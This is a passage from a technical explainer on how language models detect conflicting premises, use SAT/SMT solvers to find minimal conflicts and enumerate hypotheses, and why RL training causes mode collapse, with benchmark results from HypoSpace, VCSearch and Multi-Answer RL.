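In the last row, β is the share of the model's attempts at the problem that are correct, τ is a target that rises towards 1 during training, and λ sets the size of the reward. The model is therefore rewarded for giving up only when its success rate is below the target.

The penalty of 0.5 discourages false alarms. Suppose that the model thinks a problem is unsolvable with probability p, and that it would solve the problem with probability ε if a solution exists. An attempt earns (1 − p)ε on average, and "unsolvable" earns p − 0.5(1 − p). The attempt is the better choice when

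p < (ε + 0.5) / (ε + 1.5)

For a weak model with ε = 0.1, the threshold is 37.5%. Without the penalty, it would be 9%, and the model could score higher by calling almost everything unsolvable.

The table shows the results for two small Qwen3 models before and after training.

| Model and test problems | Solvable problems solved | Unsolvable problems recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, all | 43.4% → 69.4% | 38.8% → 87.5% |
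| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 67.9% → 69.6% | 14.8% → 40.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, all | 23.0% → 25.5% | 41.7% → 76.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, mathematics | 38.3% → 35.4% | 21.2% → 28.7% |

Most of the improvement is on puzzles. The mathematics problems are closest to questions with conflicting premises, and the larger model still failed to recognize about 60% of the unsolvable ones after training. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which did not have this training, solved 95.0% of the solvable mathematics problems but recognized only 21.2% of the unsolvable ones.

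A model's accuracy on solvable problems also limits how often it can have wrongly called them unsolvable. The trained 4B model solved 69.6% of the solvable mathematics problems, so it can't have called more than 30.4% of them unsolvable. On easy mazes, the 1.7B model recognized 95.2% of the unsolvable ones but solved none of the solvable ones, so it may have called nearly every maze unsolvable.

In shorter training runs, Peng and colleagues tested the penalty and the unsolvable examples separately. With neither, the 1.7B model recognized 68.8% of the unsolvable problems. Adding only the penalty cut this to 4.2%, because the model could lose reward by saying "unsolvable" but never earn any. Adding only the unsolvable examples raised it to 85.0%. With both, the model recognized 74.2% of the unsolvable problems and solved 24.2% of the solvable ones, instead of 21.6%.

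The improvement carried over unevenly to new kinds of puzzles. The fully trained 4B model recognized 87.0% of unsolvable logic-grid puzzles, up from 69.0%, but only 15.8% of unsolvable sliding-tile puzzles, up from zero. Because a model earns the full reward just by answering "unsolvable", this training gives it no incentive to say which conditions conflict, or that the answer is 699 without the added condition.

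### How a solver finds a minimal conflict

An *unsatisfiable* set of constraints is an inconsistent one. Solvers such as Z3 find values that satisfy every constraint, prove that no such values exist, or report that they could not decide. Such a proof covers every possible assignment, so it doesn't depend on guessing where the conflict is.

Stating the conflict also requires identifying the constraints that cause it. The *deletion method* finds a *minimal conflict*, one with no unnecessary constraints, like the group of three in the checklist example. It removes the constraints one at a time and checks whether the rest still conflict. If they do, the removed constraint was unnecessary and stays out. Otherwise, it goes back in.

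The example below applies the method to x = 3, y = 4 and x + y = 8. It includes a fourth constraint, z = 10, to show what happens to a premise that plays no part in the conflict.

| Constraint removed | Constraints left | Result | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 10 | x = 3, y = 4, x + y = 8 | Unsatisfiable | Stays out |
| x = 3 | y = 4, x + y = 8 | Satisfiable, with x = 4 | Goes back in |
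| y = 4 | x = 3, x + y = 8 | Satisfiable, with y = 5 | Goes back in |
| x + y = 8 | x = 3, y = 4 | Satisfiable | Goes back in |

The minimal conflict is x = 3, y = 4 and x + y = 8. A reply can state that the first two give a sum of 7, while the third requires 8. The method needs just one check per constraint, but it finds only one conflict. In the backpack question, it would return either the two prices or the two discounts, depending on the order in which it removes constraints.

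### How a solver lists every branch

To find all the hypotheses, an algorithm has to search for every maximal consistent subset. One such algorithm is MARCO, which Liffiton and Malik (2013), in *Enumerating Infeasibility*, set out in a few steps:

1. Choose a subset of the constraints that the search hasn't ruled out.
2. If the subset is satisfiable, keep adding constraints for as long as it stays satisfiable. The result is a maximal consistent subset. Record it, and rule out all of its subsets.
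3. If the subset is unsatisfiable, shrink it to a minimal conflict. Record that, and rule out every set that contains it.
4. Repeat until no subsets are left.

According to *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2017), MARCO chooses the largest subsets first. For x = 3, y = 4 and x + y = 8, it would start with all three constraints, find that they form a minimal conflict and rule out that set. It would then try each of the three pairs and record them all as maximal consistent sets. The backpack question has seven conditions, so it has 128 subsets, but MARCO needs to choose only six of them. Two lead to the conflicts, and the other four are the hypotheses.

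The solver can then work out an answer for each hypothesis. If the question asks for xy, the pair x = 3 and y = 4 gives 12. The solver checks that no other answer is possible by adding the constraint xy ≠ 12, which makes the problem unsatisfiable. The other two pairs give 15 and 16 in the same way, so the output is the full set of valid answers, {12, 15, 16}.

Minimal conflicts and hypotheses are closely related. *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (2014) calls a set of constraints a *minimal correction subset* if removing the set resolves every conflict and putting any of its constraints back would restore one. A minimal correction subset includes at least one constraint from each minimal conflict, and the remaining constraints form a maximal consistent subset.

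The F1 question contains two overlapping conflicts. The even split and the 95% accuracy are incompatible with the 85% recall, as calculated earlier, and also with the 90% precision, which limits accuracy to 94.4% even if the program finds every positive case. There are therefore three hypotheses. Dropping either the split or the accuracy resolves both conflicts and gives an F1 of 0.874. Someone who trusts both of those figures has to drop the precision and the recall together, which leaves F1 without a definite value.

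The number of hypotheses can grow exponentially, so a complete list isn't always feasible. Previti, Mencía and colleagues note in *Improving MCS Enumeration via Caching* that an algorithm can often produce only part of the list. Most everyday questions have few enough conflicts for a full search, but translating the question into constraints is harder than the search itself.

### Translating the question into constraints

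A solver's proof applies only to the formulas it receives, which may misrepresent the question. *VCSearch* (Tian, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this approach fails with small models, using grade-school mathematics problems altered to create 2,113 contradictory problems and 2,914 with missing information. When a model translated each problem in one step, this method rejected only 5% to 15% of the contradictory ones. A solver easily detects contradictions this simple, so most of the translations must have left them out or failed to run.

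VCSearch builds the translation gradually. A language model first drafts the unknowns and constraints. VCSearch keeps the draft if the solver finds a solution to it, and otherwise keeps only the list of unknowns. The model then revises the constraints on one unknown at a time. After each revision, the solver runs the old and new versions, and the model chooses the better one. VCSearch rejects the problem if the final version has no valid solution. Otherwise, another method can solve it.

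| Model | Contradictory problems rejected, one step | Contradictory problems rejected, VCSearch | Sound problems solved, one step | Sound problems solved, VCSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 5.0% | 53.6% | 44.0% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 15.5% | 56.9% | 61.5% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 13.4% | 62.5% | 37.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 5.9% | 38.9% | 15.1% | 35.3% |

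A solver computes the answers to sound problems without arithmetic mistakes, so the failures come mostly from translating the problems. The 7B model failed on 38.5% of sound problems when it translated them in one step, and on 22.2% with VCSearch. The second figure includes any sound problems wrongly rejected as faulty, so the false alarm rate can't be higher than that. In a version that started without the draft constraints, the model rejected 90.0% of the faulty problems but solved only 22.8% of the sound ones, which Tian and colleagues attribute to excessive rejection. They also acknowledge that VCSearch rejects any problem that doesn't suit formal tools, whether or not it is faulty.

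Some conflicts depend on knowledge that the question doesn't state. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, gives away ten and sells the rest for $2 each. A literal translation has a solution, in which she sells −1 eggs and earns −$2. The conflict appears only if the translation adds that the number of eggs can't be negative. VCSearch prompts the model to add such constraints.

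The same practice can create a conflict that the question doesn't contain, as an example in VCSearch's prompt shows. The problem asks for Josh's profit after he buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs. The repairs raise its value by 150%, to $200,000, but the problem also gives its market value as $100,000. The draft constraints represent the 150% rise as 0.5 and don't require the two values to agree. They are still unsatisfiable, because Josh would lose $30,000 at the $100,000 value and another constraint requires his profit to be at least zero.

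This is only a draft, and the example later corrects another error in it. But a solver would already reject the problem, and the minimal conflict it found would not include the 150% rise. A reply based on that conflict would wrongly tell the user that Josh can't lose money. Checking only whether a system rejects faulty problems would not reveal this mistake.

A faithful translation would give three branches. Josh makes $70,000 if the market value is wrong and loses $30,000 if the 150% rise is wrong. If the purchase price is wrong, it must have been $40,000, and he makes $10,000. A person could easily overlook the third branch, but a solver that lists every maximal consistent subset would include it.

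### Letting the model revise its translation

A newer approach trains the model to work with the solver over several turns. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three Qwen models to write formal programs, run them in Z3, and correct them based on the results. The training examples came from a larger model's successful attempts. An attempt counted as a full success only if its answer was correct and its program ran, was not trivial, and used enough of the words in the problem.

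A model can decide whether a claim follows from some premises by using Z3 to check the premises twice, once with the claim and once with its negation.

| Premises and claim | Premises and negation | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | The claim follows |
| Unsatisfiable | Satisfiable | The claim is false |
| Satisfiable | Satisfiable | The premises leave it open |
| Unsatisfiable | Unsatisfiable | The premises conflict |

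The last row holds because consistent premises describe at least one possible situation. The claim is either true or false in that situation, so at least one of the two checks would be satisfiable. A model that runs only the first check on conflicting premises would answer that the claim is false, and one that runs only the second would answer that it is true.

In one test, the trained 4B model received twelve facts and twelve rules about seven people. Both checks returned "unsatisfiable", so it checked the premises alone, confirmed that they conflict and answered "self-contradiction". The untrained model used its turns making repeated syntax errors. Ganguly and colleagues show this in individual transcripts but don't measure how often the trained model detects inconsistent premises or reports a conflict where there is none.

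Their overall results are much better than those of the small models in VCSearch, although the tests differ. Across 37 sets of questions, most of them with sound premises, training raised the 4B model's accuracy from 85.6% to 97.0%. The share of solver calls that ended in an error fell from 41.3% to 19.0% in the 4B model and from 16.9% to 5.5% in the 27B model. These errors include only programs that fail to run, not programs that run but misstate the question. Ganguly and colleagues note that no automatic check can guarantee that a translation preserves the meaning. Their own measure is based on whether the problem's words appear in the program, so a program that reverses a rule could still score highly.

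Two unsatisfiable checks can also reveal a mistake in the translation. Another question gives premises which imply that an animal called Rockie is a rabbit or a squirrel, then asks whether Rockie is a turtle. The expected answer is "uncertain", because the premises don't say that a rabbit can't be a turtle. The untrained 4B model added that assumption and answered "false".

The trained model at first found both checks satisfiable, which was enough to answer "uncertain". It then added similar assumptions, and both checks became unsatisfiable. It tested the premises together with its additions, concluded that the question didn't support the additions, and removed them rather than reporting a contradiction in the question. Both checks were satisfiable again, and it answered "uncertain". A system could make such corrections easier by linking every constraint to the sentence it came from. If a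 minimal conflict included a constraint with no source sentence, the system could check that assumption before telling the user that the question contradicts itself.

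## Why do models return to the same few answers when many are valid?

Unlike a solver, which can list every valid answer exactly once, a language model usually gives some valid answers far more often than others, so repeated attempts tend to produce the same few. Researchers call this *mode collapse* and have proposed two main causes. One is that a model commits to a single line of reasoning in its first tokens, and the other is that training rewards correct answers without rewarding variety. The evidence for training as a cause is stronger, although the examples a model is trained to imitate can matter as much as the rewards. The best models of 2025 could still produce dozens of different valid answers when the prompt included their earlier ones.

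### What repeated sampling can recover

Suppose a model gives valid answer i with probability pᵢ each time someone asks the question. The probability that N separate responses all miss this answer is (1 − pᵢ)^N. Chen and colleagues use this to calculate the expected coverage of M valid answers:

expected coverage = (1/M) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N]

A hypothetical model answers the backpack question with $42.52 in 97% of its responses and with each of the other three totals in 1%. Every response is valid, but a set of four responses would include any particular rare total only 3.9% of the time.

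| How the answers are produced | Expected coverage | Chance of getting all four totals |
|---|---|---|
| Four samples at 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% | 28% | 0.002% |
| 100 samples at 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% | 73% | 25% |
| Four samples at 25% each | 68% | 9% |
| One list of four valid totals without repeats | 100% | 100% |

Independent samples cover the most totals on average when each total is equally likely, but even then four samples miss about a third of them. A list can do better because the model's earlier answers are in its context as it writes each new one.

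In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained to give one correct medical diagnosis. Only 62% of its diagnoses were distinct when they sampled three separately, compared with 99% when they asked for three in one response.

A model may still be able to give rare answers. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) analyzes 1.1 million poems by 16 models. The models relied heavily on a few stock words, opening phrases and rhymes, but their less common poems were remarkably varied. Repeated sampling can eventually find such answers if their probability is above zero, but only slowly, as the formula shows.

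### Early commitment

Tang and colleagues argue that models return to the same few answers because next-token prediction favors developing the first hypothesis in a response over keeping several open.

*ParaThinker* (2025) describes a test of this effect, which it calls "Tunnel Vision". The researchers collected wrong solutions to competition problems from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They kept up to 1,600 tokens from the start of each solution and had the model continue from there 16 times. The more of the wrong solution they kept, the less often the model reached the right answer, even with plenty of room left to correct the mistake. This model evidently has trouble recovering from a wrong start. But recovering from a mistake is different from finishing one valid answer and starting another, and larger models may be better at both.

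*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) examines Soft Thinking, a technique that feeds a model a blend of several possible next tokens instead of just one. The blend could in principle let a model follow several lines of reasoning at once, but existing models did not do this. They could still consider hypotheses one after another, which is enough to list several answers.

Next-token training may also reduce variety by making it harder for models to plan ahead. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four artificial tasks. In one, a model learns a network in which each "parent" has several "children", then has to write two children followed by the parent they share, so it has to choose the parent before writing the children. The score was the share of outputs that were correct, absent from the training data and different from one another.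 On all four tasks, a 2-billion-parameter model scored higher when it was trained to predict several tokens at once instead of only the next one.

Nagarajan and colleagues also trained models with a random string in front of each example. These models gave varied outputs even under greedy decoding when the string was new each time. The researchers suggest that the string leads the model to settle on one plan at the start, which is easier than calculating token probabilities that average over many plans. If they are right, committing early is harmful mainly when the model keeps choosing the same plan.

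Collapse can also happen within a single response. *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (2026) studies a model trained with reinforcement learning to write two separate reasoning paths for a mathematics problem, and reports that 61.8% of 1,156 pairs were near-duplicates. The paper attributes this to the training, in which the model learned to paraphrase a successful solution instead of exploring another.

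### Rewards for one correct answer

If the answer key contains only one of the four backpack totals, a model earns no reward for the others. Adding them to the key would not fully solve the problem, because four responses of "$42.52" would earn four points, the same as four responses with different totals. *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where a patient can have several correct diagnoses.

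Such a reward can even widen the gap between a common answer and a rare one, as Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) show in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. In their simplified model, the *advantage* aᵢ of an answer is its reward minus the average reward. During training, the ratio between the probabilities of two answers changes according to

d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

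Common answers come up more often during training, so each answer's advantage is multiplied by its probability. Suppose a model answers $42.52 in 60% of attempts, $38.20 in 20%, and gives invalid totals in the rest. If valid totals earn one point and invalid totals earn none, the average reward is 0.8, and both valid totals have an advantage of 0.2. The term for $42.52 is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, while the term for $38.20 is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The gap between their probabilities therefore grows, although both earn the same reward.

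Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is unavoidable under this kind of reward. But the formula implies that if the model gives only valid answers with equal rewards, every advantage is zero and the ratios stop changing, so training preserves any existing imbalance.

They also trained Google's Gemma 3 4B on three sets of puzzles from HypoSpace, using GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt. With the standard reward, the model's samples recovered 16.0%, 31.6% and 9.5% of the valid answers. When Sinha and colleagues divided each reward by how often the answer appeared among the responses to the same prompt, recovery rose to 43.9%, 90.0% and 60.7%. This shows that the form of the reward affects coverage, but not whether the standard reward had reduced it, because the comparison doesn't include Gemma before this training.

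Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, based on a measure of difference called KL divergence. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, explain why this doesn't even out the answers. With the penalty, the ideal probability of an answer y is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

Here π_ref(y) is the original model's probability for the answer, R(y) is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Two answers with equal rewards keep their original ratio whatever the value of β, so a total that was 97 times as likely as another stays that way. When rewards differ, a weak penalty magnifies the difference. If β is 0.001, an extra reward of 0.01 multiplies the ratio by about 22,000.

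*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes this to the direction in which these methods measure KL divergence. In the usual direction, the penalty for ignoring some of the good answers is small. The opposite direction would penalize this heavily, but calculating it exactly requires samples from the ideal distribution, which are not available. GX-Chen and colleagues found that reversing the direction of the KL penalty is not enough on its own, because under common settings either direction can favor a distribution concentrated on one group of high-reward answers.

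Training can also eliminate ways of reaching an answer. In *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the example of comparing decimals. Comparing digits from left to right shows that 3.9 is greater than 3.11, but comparing 0.8 + 3.1 with 2.11 + 1.0 requires calculation. They prove that, in a toy model, rewards can drive the probability of the rarer method towards zero, and that a KL penalty helps preserve it. They warn against applying the proof directly to large models.

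Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, observed a related collapse in Qwen and Phi models. Accuracy on competition mathematics improved at first, then dropped abruptly under five training recipes, two of which included a penalty for drifting from the original model. Huang and colleagues trace the drop to the loss of alternative solution methods and show that a fixed penalty can't prevent this loss when the reward difference between methods is large enough.

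### Narrow training examples

Rewards are not always the main cause. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) examined 13 versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. They collected 16 responses to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table shows how each stage changed this diversity, as a percentage of the original model's diversity.

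| Olmo 3 line | Imitating examples | Learning from preferred responses | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think models lost most of their diversity when trained to imitate reasoning examples from just two other models. The Instruct line started from the first Think model, and further training on examples from more sources restored some of that diversity. The small number of sources is therefore a likely cause of the loss, although the two sets of examples also differed in other ways.

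The RL-Zero models, which learned only from rewards, kept nearly all their diversity, but their accuracy on grade-school mathematics also changed little. They solved 49% to 61% of the problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the original model and 93% for Think. More effective reinforcement learning might have reduced diversity further. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the original diversity on the same problems.

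Some of the lost diversity was in incorrect answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct outputs, 83% of the decline remained on an instruction-following task, but only 38% on a programming task. They also turned off the Think models' visible reasoning, which made the answers less accurate but generally no more varied. The narrowing must therefore come from the trained weights, and users can't undo it by asking for an immediate answer.

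*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research that points to a bias towards typical text and training on preferred responses as causes of this repetition. In that research, after such training, models' answers to 40% to 79% of the questions in a truthfulness test all had the same meaning. This agreement may be desirable when a question has one correct answer.

### HypoSpace and its complete answer lists

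Chen and colleagues presented HypoSpace at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. Besides the puzzle about stacks of blocks, it has two other kinds of puzzle, also with complete lists of valid hypotheses.

In the *causal* puzzle, a model has to infer a network of causes from experiments. Suppose disturbing A affects B and C, disturbing B affects only C, and disturbing C affects nothing else. A must cause B and B must cause C, but A may or may not also cause C directly, so two networks fit the data.

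In the *Boolean* puzzle, the model proposes a logical rule that relates a trait in two parents, x and y, to a trait in their offspring. If the only observation is that the offspring lacks the trait when both parents lack it, "x AND y", "x OR y" and "x" all fit. The benchmark treats "x OR y" and "y OR x" as the same rule, but its matching criteria would count "x" and "x AND (x OR y)" as different, even though they always give the same result. So some of the Boolean hypotheses that models miss may be longer versions of rules they have already found.

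Along with validity and coverage, Chen and colleagues measure *uniqueness*, the share of proposals that don't repeat an earlier one, whether or not they are valid. If a model answered the backpack question with $42.52, $42.52, $38.20 and $47.00, its validity and uniqueness would both be 75%, but its coverage would be 50%.

The table shows the coverage of seven models on the hardest original version of each puzzle and of the three strongest models on larger versions. Each model made as many proposals as there were valid hypotheses, so a perfect score required every proposal to be valid and new.

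| Model | Causal, hardest original | Causal, 160 valid | Blocks, 27 valid | Blocks, 125 valid | Boolean, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2% | 71.2% | 98.8% | 75.2% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 72.4% | 95.1% | 64.8% | 47.4% |
| Grok 4 | 99.8% | 57.7% | 99.8% | 79.2% | 36.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5% | – | 85.2% | – | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.1% | – | 48.7% | – | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | – | 14.3% | – | 14.1% |
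| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.3% | – | 6.0% | – | 11.0% |

Every network GPT-5 proposed in both causal tests was valid, but when there were 160 valid networks, it missed about 46 of them, only because it repeated networks it had already proposed. Checking only whether each answer was correct would not have revealed this.

The Boolean results have more than one cause. GPT-5's validity was only 65.1%, so many of its proposals didn't fit the data. GPT-4o's validity was slightly higher, at 68.1%, but it recovered far fewer rules because it kept repeating the same proposals. All seven models also strongly favored simple rules, and none recovered a valid rule with four or five operators on the hardest version.

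The data in HypoSpace never conflict, so these results apply to conflicting premises only by inference. A model facing conflicting premises must first notice the conflict and decide which conditions to drop. An everyday question, though, usually has far fewer than 160 valid answers, which should make them easier to list. The newest model tested is GPT-5, from August 2025, so the scores don't show what the models of late 2026 can do.

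### The effect of seeing earlier answers

Chen and colleagues explain low coverage with a formula that assumes independent samples. But as they describe the puzzles, the model receives its earlier proposals along with the data, so its proposals are not independent.

Even if all 27 valid answers were equally likely, 27 independent samples would cover only 1 − (26/27)²⁷, or 64%, of them on average. GPT-5 reached 98.8% on the block puzzle, so it must have used its earlier proposals to avoid repeats, which is much closer to writing a list than to sampling separate responses.

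The advantage shrank when there were more answers to find. With 160 valid networks, the limit for independent samples is 63%. GPT-5 scored modestly above that, at 71.2%, and Grok 4 scored below it, at 57.7%. The models may have had trouble checking each new proposal against a long history, and HypoSpace doesn't separate that problem from a preference for a few answers.

A smaller test comes closer to asking for every answer in one pass. Chen and colleagues gave three models a single Boolean observation with 40 valid rules and asked them to explain each hypothesis they considered. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 rules, Grok 4 found 22 and GPT-4o found nine. Gemini and Grok stopped on the grounds that their lists were sufficient. GPT-4o claimed to have covered all the possibilities, so a model's claim that its list is complete is poor evidence of completeness.

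### Temperature, more proposals and sorted searches

More randomness did not reliably improve coverage. The table shows the results on the hardest Boolean puzzles at three temperatures, and the change in coverage when the models made three times as many proposals.

| Model | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 | Change with three times as many proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.6% | 14.0% | 10.5% | −1.4 points |
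| Claude Opus 4 | 23.0% | 17.1% | 24.9% | +1.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.0% | 49.9% | 50.3% | −9.9 points |

Changing the cutoff for nucleus sampling had no consistent effect either. Results varied between puzzles, with standard deviations of up to 21 points, so small differences mean little. Temperature acts on individual tokens, so raising it can change the wording or introduce an error without producing a new hypothesis.

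The declines in the last column must reflect differences between runs, since adding proposals to a list never removes a valid answer. Even so, tripling the number of proposals should have produced a clear improvement if the models had only needed more attempts.

Chen and colleagues also tried *stratified decoding*, asking models separately for hypotheses at each level of complexity, such as rules with exactly four operators. On the Boolean puzzles, this raised coverage for four of the seven models, including GPT-4o (from 5.1% to 14.1%) and Claude Opus 4 (from 17.9% to 25.6%). Grok 4 found 17.2% of the complex rules with this method and none without it. But overall coverage fell by 7.7 percentage points for GPT-5, 9.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for DeepSeek-R1.

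Chen and colleagues also set the number of requests at each level using information that a user could not provide, namely how many valid hypotheses the complete list contained at that level. For the backpack question, a user could similarly ask for the total under each combination of price and discount separately, but someone would first have to find both conflicts.

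## How can a model be trained to list several answers in one response?

Prompting a model for a list already recovers many answers that it leaves out when it gives one at a time. Reinforcement learning can improve the list further by scoring it as a whole and giving credit only for distinct correct answers. Multi-Answer RL, a method of this kind from March 2026, produced better lists of three in tests on diagnosis, trivia and programming, but its published scores don't show what share of the valid answers it found.

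### Asking for a list

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, compared several prompts on 40 questions such as "Name a US state", each with at least 20 correct answers. They collected 100 answers to each question from each of eight models. The table shows the averages.

| Prompt | Correct answers found (coverage) | Responses that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per request | 10% | 100% |
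| One more answer at each turn of a conversation | 51% | 96% |
| 20 answers per request | 64% | 96% |
| 20 answers per request, with probabilities | 67% | 96% |
| The same, with 20 more at each turn of a conversation | 71% | 96% |

The last two rows are versions of *verbalized sampling*, in which the prompt asks for several responses and a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues argue that this works because each prompt has its own most likely reply. The most likely reply to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is a stock joke, but the most likely reply to "Tell me five jokes about coffee with their probabilities" is a varied list. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites related evidence that models can describe the right distribution in a single reply even when they keep giving the same answer to requests for a random draw.

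Most of the gain in the table comes from asking for a list, which raises coverage from 10% to 64%. Adding probabilities raises it by only three more points. The 71% in the last row also reflects the model's access to its earlier lists, so it isn't due to the probabilities alone.

Verbalized sampling made a larger difference in creative writing. In one test, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on preferred responses wrote poems with 24% of the original model's diversity when asked for one poem at a time, and 67% with verbalized sampling. Asking only for responses with a probability below 10% made the writing even more varied.

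*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found less benefit from the probabilities. The test used 23 simple questions whose correct answers can all be listed, such as the days of the week. After 100 answers, GPT-4o had covered 92.8% of the correct answers with a plain list and 87.2% with probabilities. Llama 3.1 8B had covered 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively.

Longer lists can contain worse answers. Liu and colleagues also gave 18 open-weight models open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each. When they asked for one answer at a time, an average of 13.7 of the 50 were distinct, with a quality of 4.9 on a ten-point scale. When they asked for every answer the model could give, the average rose to 27.8, but quality fell to 3.7. Answers near the end of a list tended to be the worst.

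Their main score adds up the quality of the distinct answers and divides by the highest possible total, so a model can do well through variety alone. A one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 scored 23.8%, compared with 21.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The OLMo model gave more distinct answers (42.6 to 27.0), but their average quality was lower (3.0 to 4.7). GPT-5.4 stopped after about seven answers per response, although it was told to give all it could think of.

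Questions like "Name a US state" are also easier than the backpack question, because a model can answer them from memory without first finding a conflict.

### How Multi-Answer RL scores a list

Puri and colleagues designed Multi-Answer RL to train models to write such lists. For each question, training takes four steps:

1. The prompt sets a number of answers, K. It tells the model to consider why each candidate could be right or wrong, and then to write exactly K different answers in numbered slots.
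2. The model writes 32 responses to the same prompt.
3. A program compares each listed answer with the stored correct answers and gives one point per match. If a list contains the same answer twice, the whole response earns nothing.
4. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, makes the responses with above-average rewards more probable.

This removes the incentive to repeat one safe answer. A list with all four of Sarah's totals earns four points, and a list that repeats $42.52 earns zero.

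If the dataset stores only one correct answer per question, the response earns a point when that answer appears anywhere in the list. The model can then score higher by listing several plausible answers when it is unsure.

A second version of the method also asks for a confidence between 0 and 1 after each answer. It subtracts a penalty when the confidences don't match the results:

reward = number of correct answers − (1/K) × Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

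Here qᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and cᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The penalty is the average squared error, known as the *Brier score*. In an example from the paper, the model lists three diagnoses for a patient with a fever who is coughing up blood. Suppose that tuberculosis and pneumonia are correct and bronchitis is not.

| Diagnosis | Confidence | Correct | Squared error |
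|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 0.4 | Yes | (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 |
| Pneumonia | 0.3 | Yes | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 |
| Bronchitis | 0.3 | No | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |

The squared errors add up to 0.94, so the penalty is 0.94 / 3 = 0.313. The reward is 2 − 0.313 = 1.687, not counting any points for following the format. With confidences of 1, 1 and 0, the model would have earned the full 2 points.

In this formula, correctness affects the reward more than confidence does. If the model replaced bronchitis with a third correct diagnosis and kept the confidence at 0.3, the penalty would rise to 0.447, but the reward would rise to 2.553. With three answers, replacing a wrong one with a right one always adds at least two-thirds of a point to the reward.

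### Results with three answers

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on three tasks. In the diagnosis task, the model diagnoses a patient from symptoms and history, and the dataset stores a set of plausible conditions. In the incomplete-evidence task, it answers trivia questions after the researchers removed one or both of the paragraphs it needs, and only one answer counts as correct. In the coding task, it writes short programs, and unit tests check them. None of the tasks was designed to have conflicting premises.

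The table compares four ways of getting three answers. The set score is what Puri and colleagues call coverage, and the token counts are totals for all three answers. For separate samples, first-answer accuracy is the accuracy of one sample picked at random.

| Task | Training and prompt | Set score | Tokens | First-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Trained on single answers, sampled three times | 0.62 | 1,191 | 0.50 |
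| Diagnosis | Trained on single answers, prompted for three | 0.67 | 695 | 0.42 |
| Diagnosis | No added training, prompted for three | 0.31 | 1,131 | 0.24 |
| Diagnosis | Multi-Answer RL | 0.79 | 677 | 0.42 |
| Incomplete evidence | Trained on single answers, sampled three times | 0.17 | 1,466 | 0.19 |
| Incomplete evidence | Trained on single answers, prompted for three | 0.23 | 551 | 0.17 |
| Incomplete evidence | No added training, prompted for three | 0.20 | 1,265 | 0.17 |
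| Incomplete evidence | Multi-Answer RL | 0.27 | 544 | 0.19 |
| Coding | Trained on single answers, sampled three times | 0.98 | 512 | 0.29 |
| Coding | Trained on single answers, prompted for three | 0.95 | 695 | 0.35 |
| Coding | No added training, prompted for three | 0.91 | 665 | 0.34 |
| Coding | Multi-Answer RL | 1.35 | 235 | 0.49 |

On diagnosis, Multi-Answer RL raised the set score from 0.62 to 0.79 and cut the number of tokens from 1,191 to 677. First-answer accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.42, so the single-answer model would be better for someone who reads only the first diagnosis.

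The model trained on single answers but prompted for three helps separate the effects of the prompt and the training. On diagnosis it used 695 tokens, so nearly all of the reduction in tokens comes from writing one response instead of three. Its set score was only 0.67, so most of the improvement comes from the new training. Its first-answer accuracy was also 0.42, which suggests that the drop in accuracy comes from asking for a list rather than from the new reward.

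On coding, prompting the single-answer model for three programs scored slightly lower than taking three separate samples and used more tokens. Multi-Answer RL used less than half as many tokens as the separate samples, and its first program was right much more often.

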